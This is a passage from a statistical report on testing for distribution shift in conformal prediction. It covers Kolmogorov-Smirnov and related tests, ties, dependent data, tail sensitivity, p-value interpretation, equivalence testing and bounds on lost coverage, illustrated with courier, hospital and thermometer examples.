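The option names in software are easy to misread. In both SciPy and R, "greater" means that the first sample's distribution function is greater, so the values in that sample tend to be smaller. If the calibration scores are the first sample, "greater" tests for larger deployment scores. In R's t-test, "greater" has the opposite meaning. SciPy also returns the score where the gap is largest and the sign of the gap there, so you can quickly check the direction.

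### Ties and coarse scores

The formulas above assume continuous scores, but some models return only a few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), two of the language-model classifiers applied to phishing emails gave 10 and 11 distinct scores, while a smaller fine-tuned model gave 1,176.

Ties make the standard p-value too large. With ten distinct scores, the two empirical distribution functions can differ at no more than nine of those scores, so their largest gap tends to be smaller than it would be for continuous data. The false alarm rate falls below γ, but the test also misses more real shifts. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Tests* gives an example with 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 in one sample and 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the other. D is 3/7 and the correct p-value is 8/33, or 0.24, but the recursion for continuous data would give 0.55. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra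 with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes the same bias in gamma-ray energies that its detector had sorted into bins.

A home-made program can err in the other direction and give a p-value that is too small. This happens if it measures the gap after each tied score, because it then finds gaps that do not exist. It should process all cases with the same score before it measures the gap.

A permutation p-value repairs the bias. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) sets out the procedure:

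1. Compute D from the data.
2. Pool all n+m scores, draw n of them at random without replacement as a new "calibration" sample, and treat the rest as the "deployment" sample.
3. Compute D for this random split, and repeat, say, 999 times.
4. Add one to the number of random splits with a D at least as large as the observed one, and divide by 1,000.

Every random split contains the same ties as the data, so the permutation p-value is valid for coarse scores and small samples. The permutation test loses little power. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) proves that the test detects a sufficiently large KS distance with high probability, a guarantee similar to the one for the usual critical value.

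R's exact calculation takes ties into account, but for larger samples the user has to request the simulation. SciPy's function assumes continuous data throughout. In a one-sided test, a company may want to treat smaller deployment scores as part of the null hypothesis, since they don't threaten coverage. *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (2025) reports an unsuccessful attempt to prove that a permutation test without random tie-breaking keeps its false-alarm rate under such a null hypothesis when scores are discrete.

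### Repeated measurements from one person

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 calibration readings from 50 patients and 1,000 deployment readings from 50 other patients. In the extreme case where each patient's 20 readings are identical, each sample contains only 50 independent values. The correct critical value would be 0.27, but the formula with n = m = 1,000 gives 0.061. The p-value is far too small, so two groups of patients from the same population will regularly look like a shift.

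Real readings lie between this extreme and independence. If any two readings from one patient have correlation ρ, then n readings, with r from each patient, carry roughly as much information as n/(1 + (r−1)ρ) independent ones. With r = 20 and ρ = 0.5, 1,000 readings are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) finds that the t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test also produce too many false alarms when they ignore the grouping.

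The analyst can fix this by shuffling patients instead of readings. Each random split keeps all 20 of a patient's readings together, and the analyst recomputes D from all the readings. The number of patients then limits how small the p-value can be. With four patients in each sample, it cannot fall below the 2/70 from the earlier four-against-four example, even if each patient has thousands of readings.

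If the same patients supply both samples, the p-value can be too small or too large. Repeated readings from each patient push it down because each sample contains less information than its size suggests, while the shared patients push it up because they make the two samples more alike than independent samples would be. The analyst can instead compute the p-value by randomly swapping the labels "calibration" and "deployment" within each patient, as long as each patient's two sets of readings would be interchangeable without a shift.

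### Dependence over time

Successive cases often resemble each other. If it snows one afternoon, every delivery that afternoon is late, and a deployment sample from that week may look shifted even though such weeks are normal in winter. *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for the CMB* (2011), on the cosmic microwave background, explains how this affects D. Positively correlated values cluster together and cover less of their range, so the empirical distribution is further from the true one and the p-value is too small. Negative correlation has the opposite effect but is less common in practice.

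*Instability and Information* (2015) compared pairs of time series generated by the same model with the same parameters. The p-values were too low, and they fell further as the series grew longer, so collecting more data does not help. Thinning the series, for example by keeping only every tenth value, reduces the problem, but the p-values approached their correct level slowly as the spacing increased.

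If neighbouring values have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is roughly a fraction (1−ρ)/(1+ρ) of the actual n. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies this ratio to KS tests on a language model's uncertainty at each successive token, in 18,705 generated texts. At a correlation of 0.061 the ratio is 0.89, which the paper treats as a modest loss of power. But a test that still uses the full n also raises too many false alarms, perhaps 7% or 8% at a nominal 5%. About 16% of the texts had correlations beyond ±0.3. If the correlation were +0.3 in both samples, the false-alarm rate would be roughly 20 to 25%.

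The usual fix is to resample blocks of consecutive cases, with each block longer than the dependence lasts. The courier company could shuffle whole days between the two samples, or whole weeks if bad weather tends to persist. *A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (2025) uses block permutation this way in a kernel test. Block methods are only approximately valid, because neighbouring blocks still depend on each other a little. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) resamples blocks for a related one-sample KS test, and found 100 or 200 values adequate when dependence was weak. Stronger dependence distorted the p-values more, especially when it was positive.

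### Scores from the training data

If the analyst compares scores on new data with scores on the data used to fit the model, the p-value will be too small. For example, if a linear regression with 100 coefficients is fitted to 500 cases and the noise has standard deviation 1, the training residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.9, and residuals on new cases from the same source have one of about 1.1. The KS distance between the two distributions of absolute residuals is about 0.1. The critical value for two samples of 500 is 0.086, so the test will reject more often than not even though nothing has shifted. Flexible models that fit their training data almost exactly produce much larger differences.

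Permutation cannot fix this, because it relies on the labels "training" and "new" being interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and fitting the model has already made the two groups different. A separate calibration set fixes the problem, and Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the scoring function before computing its scores. After any change to the model, both samples need new scores from the same version. Fitting a model does not change the raw input columns, so a test that compares training inputs with new inputs is valid.

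### Weakness in the tails

A 90% or 99% score threshold lies in the upper tail of the score distribution, where the KS test is least sensitive. If both samples come from the same distribution, the gap between their empirical distribution functions has standard deviation √(t(1−t)) × √((n+m)/(nm)) at the score with a fraction t of the distribution below it. This standard deviation is largest at the median and shrinks towards both ends, but the critical value is the same everywhere. A gap therefore triggers a rejection at γ = 0.05 only if it exceeds 2.7 standard deviations at the median, 4.5 at the 90% point and almost 14 at the 99% point.

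*Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) expresses this as a false-alarm rate for each point. For a one-sided test with a large sample at γ = 0.05, the rate is highest at the median, at about 0.7%, and falls to zero in the tails. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) gives an example for the one-sample test. The null hypothesis is that 20 values come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Five of them exceed one million, which is impossible under that hypothesis, yet the p-value is 0.14. The p-value is similarly large with 500 such values out of 200,000.

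Suppose prediction sets have a target coverage of 99% and each sample has 1,000 scores. If coverage falls to 97%, the error rate triples, but the gap at the threshold is only 0.02, a third of the critical value of 0.061. Coverage would have to drop to about 93% for the gap at that point alone to cause a rejection.

The test does better when a shift also changes the middle of the distribution. The worn thermometer stretched all the residuals, and the KS distance was 0.19. Shifts that severely affect only a few cases are harder to detect. If 3% of deliveries start to go badly wrong and the rest stay as before, the KS distance is at most 0.03. Each sample needs about 4,100 scores to bring the critical value down to 0.03. The same shift lowers coverage from 90% to about 87%, or from 99% to about 96%.

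### Alternative tests

One remedy is to divide the gap at each score by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. Goldman and Kaplan explain that this makes the test too sensitive in the extreme tails. They instead choose a separate limit for each ordered value, so that every point has the same small false-alarm rate. *A Tail Sensitive Test for Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Meissner, 2012) and *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012) develop other weighted versions. An analyst can obtain the p-value by permutation whatever the weights.

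The Anderson-Darling test averages the squared gap over the whole distribution instead of taking its maximum. With Ĥ for the empirical distribution function of the pooled scores, its statistic is

A² = nm/(n+m) × ∫ (F̂ − Ĝ)² / (Ĥ(1 − Ĥ)) dĤ.

The Anderson-Darling weight 1/(Ĥ(1−Ĥ)) is 4 at the median, 11 at the 90% point and 101 at the 99% point. Small gaps of the same sign over a wide range add up, so the Anderson-Darling test is often a better default than the KS test for upper-tail thresholds. However, its statistic is a single total and does not locate the difference. Goldman and Kaplan prove that a KS test lets the analyst declare a difference at every score where the gap exceeds the critical value, with a total false-alarm rate of at most γ, so she can check the score threshold itself.

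Kuiper's test uses the sum D⁺ + D⁻, which is the largest difference between the samples in the share of cases that fall within any one interval. It is useful when the staircases cross, as they do after a change in spread. For the signed residuals of the worn thermometer, the KS distance is about 0.10 and the Kuiper distance is 0.19, while the constant in the critical value rises only from 1.358 to 1.747. Kuiper's statistic also suits time-of-day data, because it does not depend on which hour starts the cycle. It helps little with a rare, severe failure, because 3% of cases still add at most 0.03 to the statistic. *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) provides exact methods for both statistics.

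The Berk-Jones test targets the tails most directly. In its one-sample form, it asks at each score how improbable the observed count below that score would be if the reference distribution were correct, and measures this with a binomial likelihood ratio. The statistic is the maximum over s of

m × [Ĝ ln(Ĝ/F) + (1−Ĝ) ln((1−Ĝ)/(1−F))],

where F is the reference distribution function. Take m = 1,000 deployment scores. A difference between F = 0.50 and Ĝ = 0.52 contributes 0.8, while a difference between F = 0.99 and Ĝ = 0.97 contributes 13.2, although both gaps are 0.02. When the reference is a calibration sample of moderate size, the analyst should compare the two observed fractions with a two-sample likelihood ratio and compute the p-value by permutation.

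All these tests require one number per case. In two or more dimensions, the cases have no single order, so the result depends on the corner where the cumulative count starts. Peacock's test extends the KS test to two dimensions by trying all the corners. *Stealing galaxies from galaxy clusters* (2025) uses Peacock's test alongside a Cramér test and a test that compares estimated densities.

Kernel tests are more practical when the data have many dimensions. Maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel test from the image experiments, uses a function k(a, b) that is near 1 for similar cases and near 0 for dissimilar ones. Its squared statistic is the average similarity within the calibration set, plus the average within the deployment sample, minus twice the average between them. If both samples come from one distribution, the result is close to zero, and the p-value is computed by permutation. Unlike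 separate KS tests, a kernel test can detect a change in the relationship between columns, but its power depends on how the analyst scales the columns and how quickly k falls with distance. It also requires computing k for every pair of cases, which is about two million pairs for two samples of 1,000.

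## What a significant or non-significant result establishes

Suppose the courier company compares 1,000 calibration scores with 1,000 deployment scores, and the KS test gives a p-value of 0.003. The company then has good evidence that the two score distributions differ, or that one of the test's conditions did not hold.

According to the American Statistical Association's first principle in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a small p-value casts doubt on the null hypothesis or on the assumptions behind the calculation. A snowy week, several readings from each patient or a change in the scoring function can produce a p-value of 0.003 without any lasting shift. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in particle physics. Physicists compare collider data with simulations of the accepted theory, and a rejection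 may come from an error in the simulator instead of a new particle.

If the conditions hold, the result is also evidence against exchangeability. *WATCH* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a single new case whose score has an extreme rank among the calibration scores.

### Why a rejection does not prove lost coverage

The theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage if the data are exchangeable. If they are not, the theorem does not apply, and coverage could be 50%, 90% or 99%. A rejection therefore removes the company's reason to expect 90% coverage without giving it a reason to expect less.

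*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an extreme example of a shift that doesn't affect prediction intervals. An input X and an outcome Y are both Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ½. The best prediction of Y is X/2, and the residual Y − X/2 has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.87. The mean of X then shifts to 20 and the mean of Y to 10. The old and new data form two separate clusters, so a KS test on the inputs would give a statistic of 1, the largest possible value. But the residual still has mean 10 − 20/2 = 0 and the same standard deviation, so the prediction intervals are as narrow as before and contain Y just as often.

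A much smaller shift can reduce coverage far more. If both means move from 0 to 2, the residual has mean 1, and coverage with a fixed 90% threshold falls to about 69%. The larger shift is harmless only if the rule Y ≈ X/2 still holds at X = 20, where the forecaster has no data. A model fitted to inputs near 0 would often extrapolate badly. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open how often such perfectly hidden shifts can occur with scores used in practice.

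Even a real change in the score distribution can leave coverage unchanged. If the courier's small errors become smaller while 10% of errors still exceed the 9-minute threshold, the KS test on the scores can reject even though coverage is still exactly 90%. Other shifts do change coverage, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) notes that it falls when a hard subgroup makes up a larger share of the data and rises when an easy one does.

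*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured the drop in coverage on eight classification tasks from one supply-chain dataset. The prediction sets had a target coverage of 90% and were calibrated on data from February to July 2020, then tested on later months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Although all eight tasks went through the same period, the drop ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Three standard shift detectors detected a shift on every task, and their outputs had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the drop in coverage.

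Eight tasks from one dataset are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Lee also treated a value above 0.002 on one of the detectors, the population stability index, as a detected shift, whereas the usual alarm level in credit scoring is 0.1. That threshold does not affect the spread in coverage, though. The 0.1-point drop was statistically significant because 50 repetitions with different random seeds were enough to detect even a trivial difference.

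### What the p-value leaves out

A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so it doesn't measure the size of the shift. As the examples above show, it doesn't measure harm either. It also doesn't identify the cause, since a closed bridge, a snowstorm or a faulty clock in the couriers' app could each produce the same two samples of scores.

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't also be the probability of that assumption. Reading a p-value of 0.003 as a 0.3% chance that nothing has shifted is another common mistake, and Wasserstein and Lazar warn against it. To find the probability that an alarm is real, you need to know how common shifts are and how often the test detects them.

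Suppose the company tests 10,000 samples, and 5% of them contain a material shift, meaning one large enough to matter. The other 95% contain no shift. The test has γ = 0.05 and a power of 60% against material shifts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material shift | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| No shift | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 775 | 9,225 | 10,000 |

Only 300 of the 775 alarms, about 39%, are real. If half of all samples contained a material shift, 92% of the same test's alarms would be real. The calculation treats all alarms alike, although a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ is much stronger evidence than one just below 0.05.

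A stricter significance level raises the share of alarms that are real, but it also makes the test miss more material shifts. With γ = 0.01, the power might fall to about 36%. The company would then get 180 real alarms and 95 false ones, so 65% of alarms would be real, but it would miss 320 material shifts instead of 200.

A second test on fresh data can also help confirm an alarm. An alarm multiplies the odds of a material shift by 0.60/0.05 = 12, which takes them from 1:19 to 12:19. A second, independent alarm would take them to 144:19, a probability of 88%. That probability is too high if both tests use the same calibration set, because an unusual calibration set can cause both alarms.

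The assumption that the other 95% of samples contain no shift is also optimistic. Many would contain small, harmless shifts. If the test detected those 20% of the time, it would raise 1,900 alarms about them, and only 14% of all alarms would concern a material shift. That share falls as sample size increases.

### The effect of sample size

The critical value is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The first two columns of the table below use the earlier formula with γ = 0.05 and samples of equal size. The other two refer to the earlier weather station, whose prediction intervals are ±1.645 °C. The third column gives the thermometer bias at which the KS distance between the old and new signed residuals equals the critical value. With a bias of this size, the test rejects at least about half the time.

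| Scores in each sample | Smallest significant KS statistic | Equivalent thermometer bias | Coverage with that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.49 °C | 86.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.15 °C | 89.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.048 °C | 89.96% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.005 °C | 89.9996% |

A rejection with 100 scores usually means there has been a noticeable shift, but with a million scores the test can detect a bias of 0.005 degrees, which has no practical effect on coverage.

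The p-value falls rapidly as the samples grow, even if the difference between them stays the same. For a KS statistic of 0.01, the p-value is 0.70 with 10,000 scores in each sample, 0.00009 with 100,000 and about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with a million.

Two real populations are hardly ever exactly the same, so a test of exact equality will eventually reject if the analyst collects enough data. *On approximate validation of models* (del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán, 2019) traces this problem to Berkson, who noticed in 1938 that chi-squared tests reject almost any model when the sample is large. In 1954, Hodges and Lehmann proposed widening the null hypothesis to include distributions close enough to the model to be useful.

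Kania and colleagues study a modern form of this idea, tolerant testing. Its null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at most some tolerance, so a rejection is evidence of a larger distance. A wider tolerance generally makes the test less powerful. But in several of the models they analyse, a small tolerance reduces power very little, because the smallest detectable excess over the tolerance has the same order of magnitude as the smallest distance detectable in a test of exact equality.

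*Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) applies the KS statistic to such a null hypothesis, but notes that two distributions can have a small KS distance and a large total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. In its example, the KS distance is 0.1 and the total variation distance is 0.2, and the KS-based test fails to detect the larger distance even in large samples. This limitation matters less for split conformal prediction, where coverage depends only on the share of scores below one threshold.

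### What a non-rejection supports

Now suppose the p-value is 0.40. The company has found no good evidence of a difference, but this does not establish that the distributions are the same. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, emphasise that a test may fail to reject simply because it lacks power.

The worn thermometer, which cut coverage to 73%, gave a KS distance of 0.19 between the absolute residuals from calibration and deployment. With 100 residuals in each sample, the critical value is also 0.19, so the test fails to detect this severe failure nearly half the time. A company that wants to pass the test could do so by collecting less data.

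Even with larger samples, the test cannot detect dependence between cases. If it is run on inputs or predictions, it also cannot detect a change only in how outcomes depend on inputs. The result applies only to the period of the deployment sample, so it does not cover later changes, such as the bridge closing the next day.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Pharmacologists developed such tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. Failing to find a difference would be weak support for that claim, since a small enough trial would miss even a large difference. The manufacturer must instead provide evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin agreed beforehand.

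For two distributions F and G with a distance d(F, G), Liu and Gandy write the hypotheses as

H₀: d(F, G) ≥ θ against H₁: d(F, G) < θ,

where θ is the margin. A rejection now supports the claim that the distributions are close. The significance level γ limits the probability of declaring them equivalent when the distance is θ or more. With too little data the test cannot reject, and the company has to treat the shift as a possibility.

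With the KS distance, the company can proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at the data, choose the largest KS distance it is willing to tolerate, say θ = 0.05.
2. Compute the KS statistic and a 95% upper confidence limit for the true distance.
3. Declare the distributions equivalent only if the upper limit is below θ.

A simple, conservative upper limit, which the next section explains, is the statistic plus about 0.09 with 1,000 scores in each sample, or plus about 0.03 with 10,000. With 1,000 scores, the company could not establish equivalence at θ = 0.05 even if the two empirical distributions were identical. With 10,000, it would need a statistic below about 0.02, which two samples from the same distribution give about 95% of the time.

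The ordinary test and the equivalence test can both reject on the same data. With a million scores in each sample and a KS statistic of 0.01, the ordinary test shows that the distributions differ, and the equivalence test shows that they differ by less than 0.05. With 100 scores in each sample and a statistic of 0.10, neither test rejects, so the company can't draw either conclusion.

Liu and Gandy developed equivalence tests based on maximum mean discrepancy, which also work for data with several columns. The version that uses a normal approximation has high power but produces too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. A bootstrap version, which resamples the data to estimate the sampling error, controls these false findings better in their experiments but has less power. For predicted classes, *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (2023) gives a two-sample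 bootstrap test in which the distance can be the largest difference in any class frequency.

The hardest part is choosing the margin. Liu and Gandy suggest using the data to find the smallest margin at which the test reaches a power specified in advance. This guarantees a useful test, but the margin then depends on what can be detected with the available sample rather than on how much shift the company can tolerate. For a prediction guarantee, it makes more sense to base the margin on the largest acceptable loss of coverage and collect enough data to test for that.

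Equivalence within a margin is still weaker than exchangeability. The test assumes independent draws, and its conclusion applies only to the quantity it compares.

### Deploying only after a passed test

Many teams use the KS test as a gate, deploying the prediction sets if the test does not reject and investigating otherwise. The gate uses the calibration scores, which seems to conflict with the earlier rule that the calibration set should play no part in decisions about the model, but the harm is limited when the data are exchangeable.

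Assume that the calibration set, the deployment sample and the next case are exchangeable together. The prediction set then misses the next outcome with probability at most α, and the test passes with probability at least 1 − γ. Misses that follow a pass are only some of all misses, so

P(miss | pass) ≤ P(miss)/P(pass) ≤ α/(1 − γ).

With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.105, so coverage given a pass is at least (0.90 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 89.5%. With γ = 0.20, the bound falls to 87.5%.

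This worst case requires every rejection to occur when the next case would have been covered. If all draws are independent, the loss is much smaller, because the test result is related to the next case's coverage only through the calibration set. With n = 1,000, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of only about 0.95 percentage points. Even if the test rejected the 5% of calibration sets with the highest coverage, the rest would average about 89.9% coverage.

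If the data are not exchangeable, passing the KS test does not guarantee coverage. For the worn thermometer, a KS test on the predictions passes about 95% of the time, and coverage is 73% whether it passes or not. In the example with 10,000 samples, 200 of the 9,225 passes contain a material shift. If coverage is 73% in those and 90% in the others, average coverage after a pass is 89.6%, compared with 89.2% without the gate. The gate slightly improves the average because it blocks 300 deployments with a material shift, but coverage is still 73% in the 200 it lets through. The average also depends on how common shifts are, which the company usually doesn't know.

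Repeating the test until the result is non-significant makes it much more likely to miss a shift. A single test with 60% power misses a shift 40% of the time, but the chance that at least one of three independent tests misses it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

### P-values or effect sizes

Since a p-value can be tiny for a harmless shift, some statisticians prefer to report an effect size, which directly measures how large the difference is. According to the ASA's principles, "any effect, no matter how tiny, can produce a small p-value" if the sample is large enough, and nobody should base a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research in information systems, found that many studies with large samples relied only on a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient to support their hypotheses.

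Giles (2016), in a blog post on econometrics, reports that Shmueli proposed addressing the problem with effect sizes, confidence intervals and certain charts, and illustrated these remedies with 341,136 observations from eBay camera auctions. For shift monitoring, the KS statistic is itself an effect size, and the monitoring company NannyML recommends looking at it alongside the p-value.

An analyst can also convert the difference into a sample size. del Barrio and colleagues discuss Lindsay and Liu's credibility index, which is the subsample size at which a test rejects half the time. For the KS test with samples of equal size, the index is roughly 3.7 divided by the squared KS distance. It is about 100 scores for the worn thermometer and about 37,000 for a KS distance of 0.01. An analyst with a million scores can estimate the index by repeating the test on small subsamples, but del Barrio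 and colleagues caution that this works only if the subsamples are much smaller than the full sample.

The KS statistic can mislead when reported alone. It is never negative, so sampling error pushes it above zero even if nothing has shifted. With 100 scores in each sample, its average without a shift is about 0.12, and a monitor that raised an alarm at 0.1 or above would raise a false alarm about 70% of the time. With 10,000 scores in each sample, the same monitor would practically never raise a false alarm. The p-value accounts for sample size.

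Estimating the size of a shift also takes more data than detecting it. NannyML simulated Gaussian data with a shifted mean and counted a result as successful only if the test did not reject when there was no shift, rejected when there was one, and gave a KS statistic within 10% of the true distance. Small shifts required large samples to meet this standard reliably. The simulations also showed that a change in spread affects the KS statistic less than a change in mean. If two Gaussian distributions have the same mean, their KS distance cannot exceed 0.5, however much their spreads differ.

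The KS distance also doesn't measure how much a shift harms coverage. In the earlier example, the better thermometer raised coverage, yet its KS distance on absolute residuals was 0.17, almost as large as the worn thermometer's 0.19.

The econometrician Spanos defends significance tests but agrees that large samples cause a problem. He considers the common rule of lowering the significance level as the sample grows a partial remedy. He proposes assessing severity after the test to determine which differences the data support. A claim that the distance exceeds some value passes severely if a distance no larger than that value would probably have produced a smaller statistic. With a million scores in each sample and a KS statistic of 0.01, the data strongly support a distance above 0.005 but not one above 0.02. In practice, a confidence interval would lead to a similar conclusion.

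The other disagreement is about how to respond to an alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) criticise a proposal by Vovk and colleagues to retrain a model once a test finds that the data no longer come from one distribution. Unnecessary alarms cause delays and make deployment more expensive. In one of their examples, a class falls from 70% to 30% of cases, but the classifier still separates the two classes well, so it does not need retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas would raise an alarm only when the model's average loss has increased by more than a stated tolerance.

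The best argument for keeping the KS test as an early warning is that their method needs at least some true labels. A bank that must wait years to see which loans default can compare this month's applicants with last year's immediately. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a shift can damage performance to any degree, although shifts in practice are often benign. A modest effort to investigate an alarm is therefore reasonable. Retraining or withdrawing the model is a much bigger step and requires evidence about the size of the shift and its effect on coverage.

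What the test compares matters at least as much as whether the analyst relies on a p-value or an effect size. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that every kind of shift affects the guarantee through the scores. In Lee's supply-chain data, the KS distance between the calibration and test scores was as large as 0.96 on the tasks where coverage collapsed. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that the loss of coverage from a violation of exchangeability can be quantified, so an analyst who has the scores can report a bound on that loss instead of a yes-or-no test result.

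## How a distance between score distributions limits the loss of coverage

Such a bound follows from comparing the distribution functions of the calibration and deployment scores at the score threshold.

### From a vertical gap to lost coverage

Let F be the distribution function of the calibration scores and G that of the deployment scores. Both describe whole populations, not samples. Suppose the courier company keeps its threshold at 9 minutes. Coverage is then F(9) for deliveries like those in the calibration set and G(9) for deliveries now. For any fixed threshold q, the company therefore loses

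F(q) − G(q),

which is the vertical gap between the two distribution functions at the threshold. If F(9) is 0.90 and G(9) is 0.84, coverage falls by six percentage points. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, start from the same identity but take the absolute value, so their coverage gap also counts sets that cover more than promised.

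The KS distance d is the largest gap between F and G at any score. Coverage at a fixed threshold therefore cannot fall by more than d, whatever kind of shift caused the change.

In split conformal prediction the threshold depends on the calibration scores, and the guarantee averages over them. Assume that the calibration scores are independent draws from F and that the new score is an independent draw from G. Given the calibration scores, the new score falls at or below q with probability G(q). Average coverage is the mean of this probability over calibration sets:

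E[G(q)] = E[F(q)] − E[F(q) − G(q)].

The first term on the right is the average coverage without a shift, which is at least 1 − α by the rank argument from the start of this report. The second term is an average of vertical gaps, so it is at most d. Average coverage in deployment is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove this result together with an upper limit. If all n+1 scores are independent and continuous, and the n calibration scores share one distribution, then

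1 − α − d ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + d + 1/(n+1).

With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, average coverage lies between 85% and 95.1%. Only the upper limit requires the scores to be continuous, because ties can raise E[F(q)] but cannot lower it.

This lower limit is the best possible without more information about the shift. Suppose that 5% of deliveries, which all used to have errors below one minute, start to arrive an hour late. The share of errors at or below s then drops by 0.05 for every s between one minute and an hour. The KS distance is therefore 0.05, and coverage at a 9-minute threshold falls by the full five percentage points.

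Coverage falls only where F lies above G, so the lower limit can use the largest value of F(s) − G(s), the population version of D⁺, in place of d. If G is never below F, meaning that deployment scores are smaller throughout the distribution, this one-sided distance is zero and average coverage stays at or above 1 − α.

The limit on the average loss of coverage also applies to the single threshold a company uses. With 1,000 calibration scores, the Beta law implies that F(q) is at least 88.4% for 95 out of 100 calibration sets. If d is 0.05, the thresholds from those sets cover at least 83.4% of deliveries after the shift.

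Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical value of such corrected guarantees debatable. The distance d is a property of the two populations, so collecting more calibration data does not reduce it. Still, a company that knows that d is at most 0.02 can replace its 90% guarantee with an 88% one, which may be good enough.

### The older bound with total variation distance

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani had already bounded the loss in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. They used total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Their argument compares the sequence of n+1 scores with the sequence that results from swapping the new score with the i-th calibration score. If the data are exchangeable, no swap alters the joint distribution. Otherwise, the loss of coverage is at most

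1/(n+1) × Σᵢ TV(original sequence, sequence after swap i).

This bound holds even if the scores are dependent and the calibration scores have different distributions. If all scores are independent, swapping a calibration score with the new score changes the distribution at only two positions, and the bound becomes 2/(n+1) times the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration score's distribution and the new score's. If the calibration scores also share one distribution, the bound is 2n/(n+1) × TV(F, G), which is almost twice the total variation distance for large n.

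The KS distance compares the distributions only on events of the form "the score is at most s", so it is never larger than the total variation distance. For independent scores with one calibration distribution, the KS bound is therefore at most about half the older bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* also removes the factor of two without using the KS distance, by giving a short proof that the loss in this setting is at most TV(F, G).

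For the worn thermometer, the KS distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of absolute residuals is 0.19, so the KS bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to as low as 71%. Actual coverage is 73%. The total variation distance is also 0.19, because the two densities cross only once, but the older bound doubles this distance and so allows coverage as low as 51%.

The total variation distance can also be large when coverage barely changes. Suppose the weather station's software starts to round each absolute residual to the nearest tenth of a degree. The probability that a score is a multiple of 0.1 rises from zero to one, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. But the KS distance is only about 0.04, and coverage changes by about a tenth of a percentage point.

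Paul and Kuchibhotla construct a more extreme example, in which every calibration score has a different distribution. The i-th score is always (i − ½)/n, so the n scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The new score is uniform on the same range. Taken together, the calibration scores look almost exactly like a uniform sample, but each one is a fixed number, so its distribution has total variation distance 1 from that of the new score. The older bound on the loss of coverage is 2n/(n+1), close to 2, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

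The KS distance between the average of the n calibration distributions and the uniform distribution is 1/(2n). From this, Paul and Kuchibhotla obtain a coverage of at least 0.9 − 3/(2n), or 89.85% with 1,000 scores. This guarantee is close to the target, but it applies to a wider prediction set. When calibration scores have different distributions, their method replaces the usual rank with n + 1 − ⌊2nα/3⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the loss of coverage is at most three times the KS distance. With 1,000 scores, the threshold is the 935th smallest score instead of the 901st, and the set actually covers about 93% of new cases.

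The ordinary set has a separate bound, which adds a penalty for differences among the calibration distributions. In this example the penalty exceeds 9, so the bound is as useless as the older one, even though the ordinary set covers 90.05%. The example therefore supports the KS distance as a measure of the shift, but it doesn't show that the ordinary set keeps a useful guarantee when calibration scores come from different distributions, as they would for a company whose calibration data span twelve months with different traffic.

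If the scores depend on each other, the KS distance between F and G is no longer enough to bound the loss of coverage. Paul and Kuchibhotla return to total variation for this case, with a bound that is never larger than the older one. They compare the original sequence with the average over all swaps, instead of measuring each swap separately. Both versions require the joint distribution of all n+1 scores, which an analyst can rarely estimate from a single series of data without a model of the dependence.

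### Why the distance must be between scores

The bound works because coverage is the probability of an event defined by the score. A KS distance between predictions limits the change in the probability of events such as "the predicted time is at most 30 minutes", which have no fixed relation to coverage. For example, the worn thermometer lowered coverage without changing the predictions.

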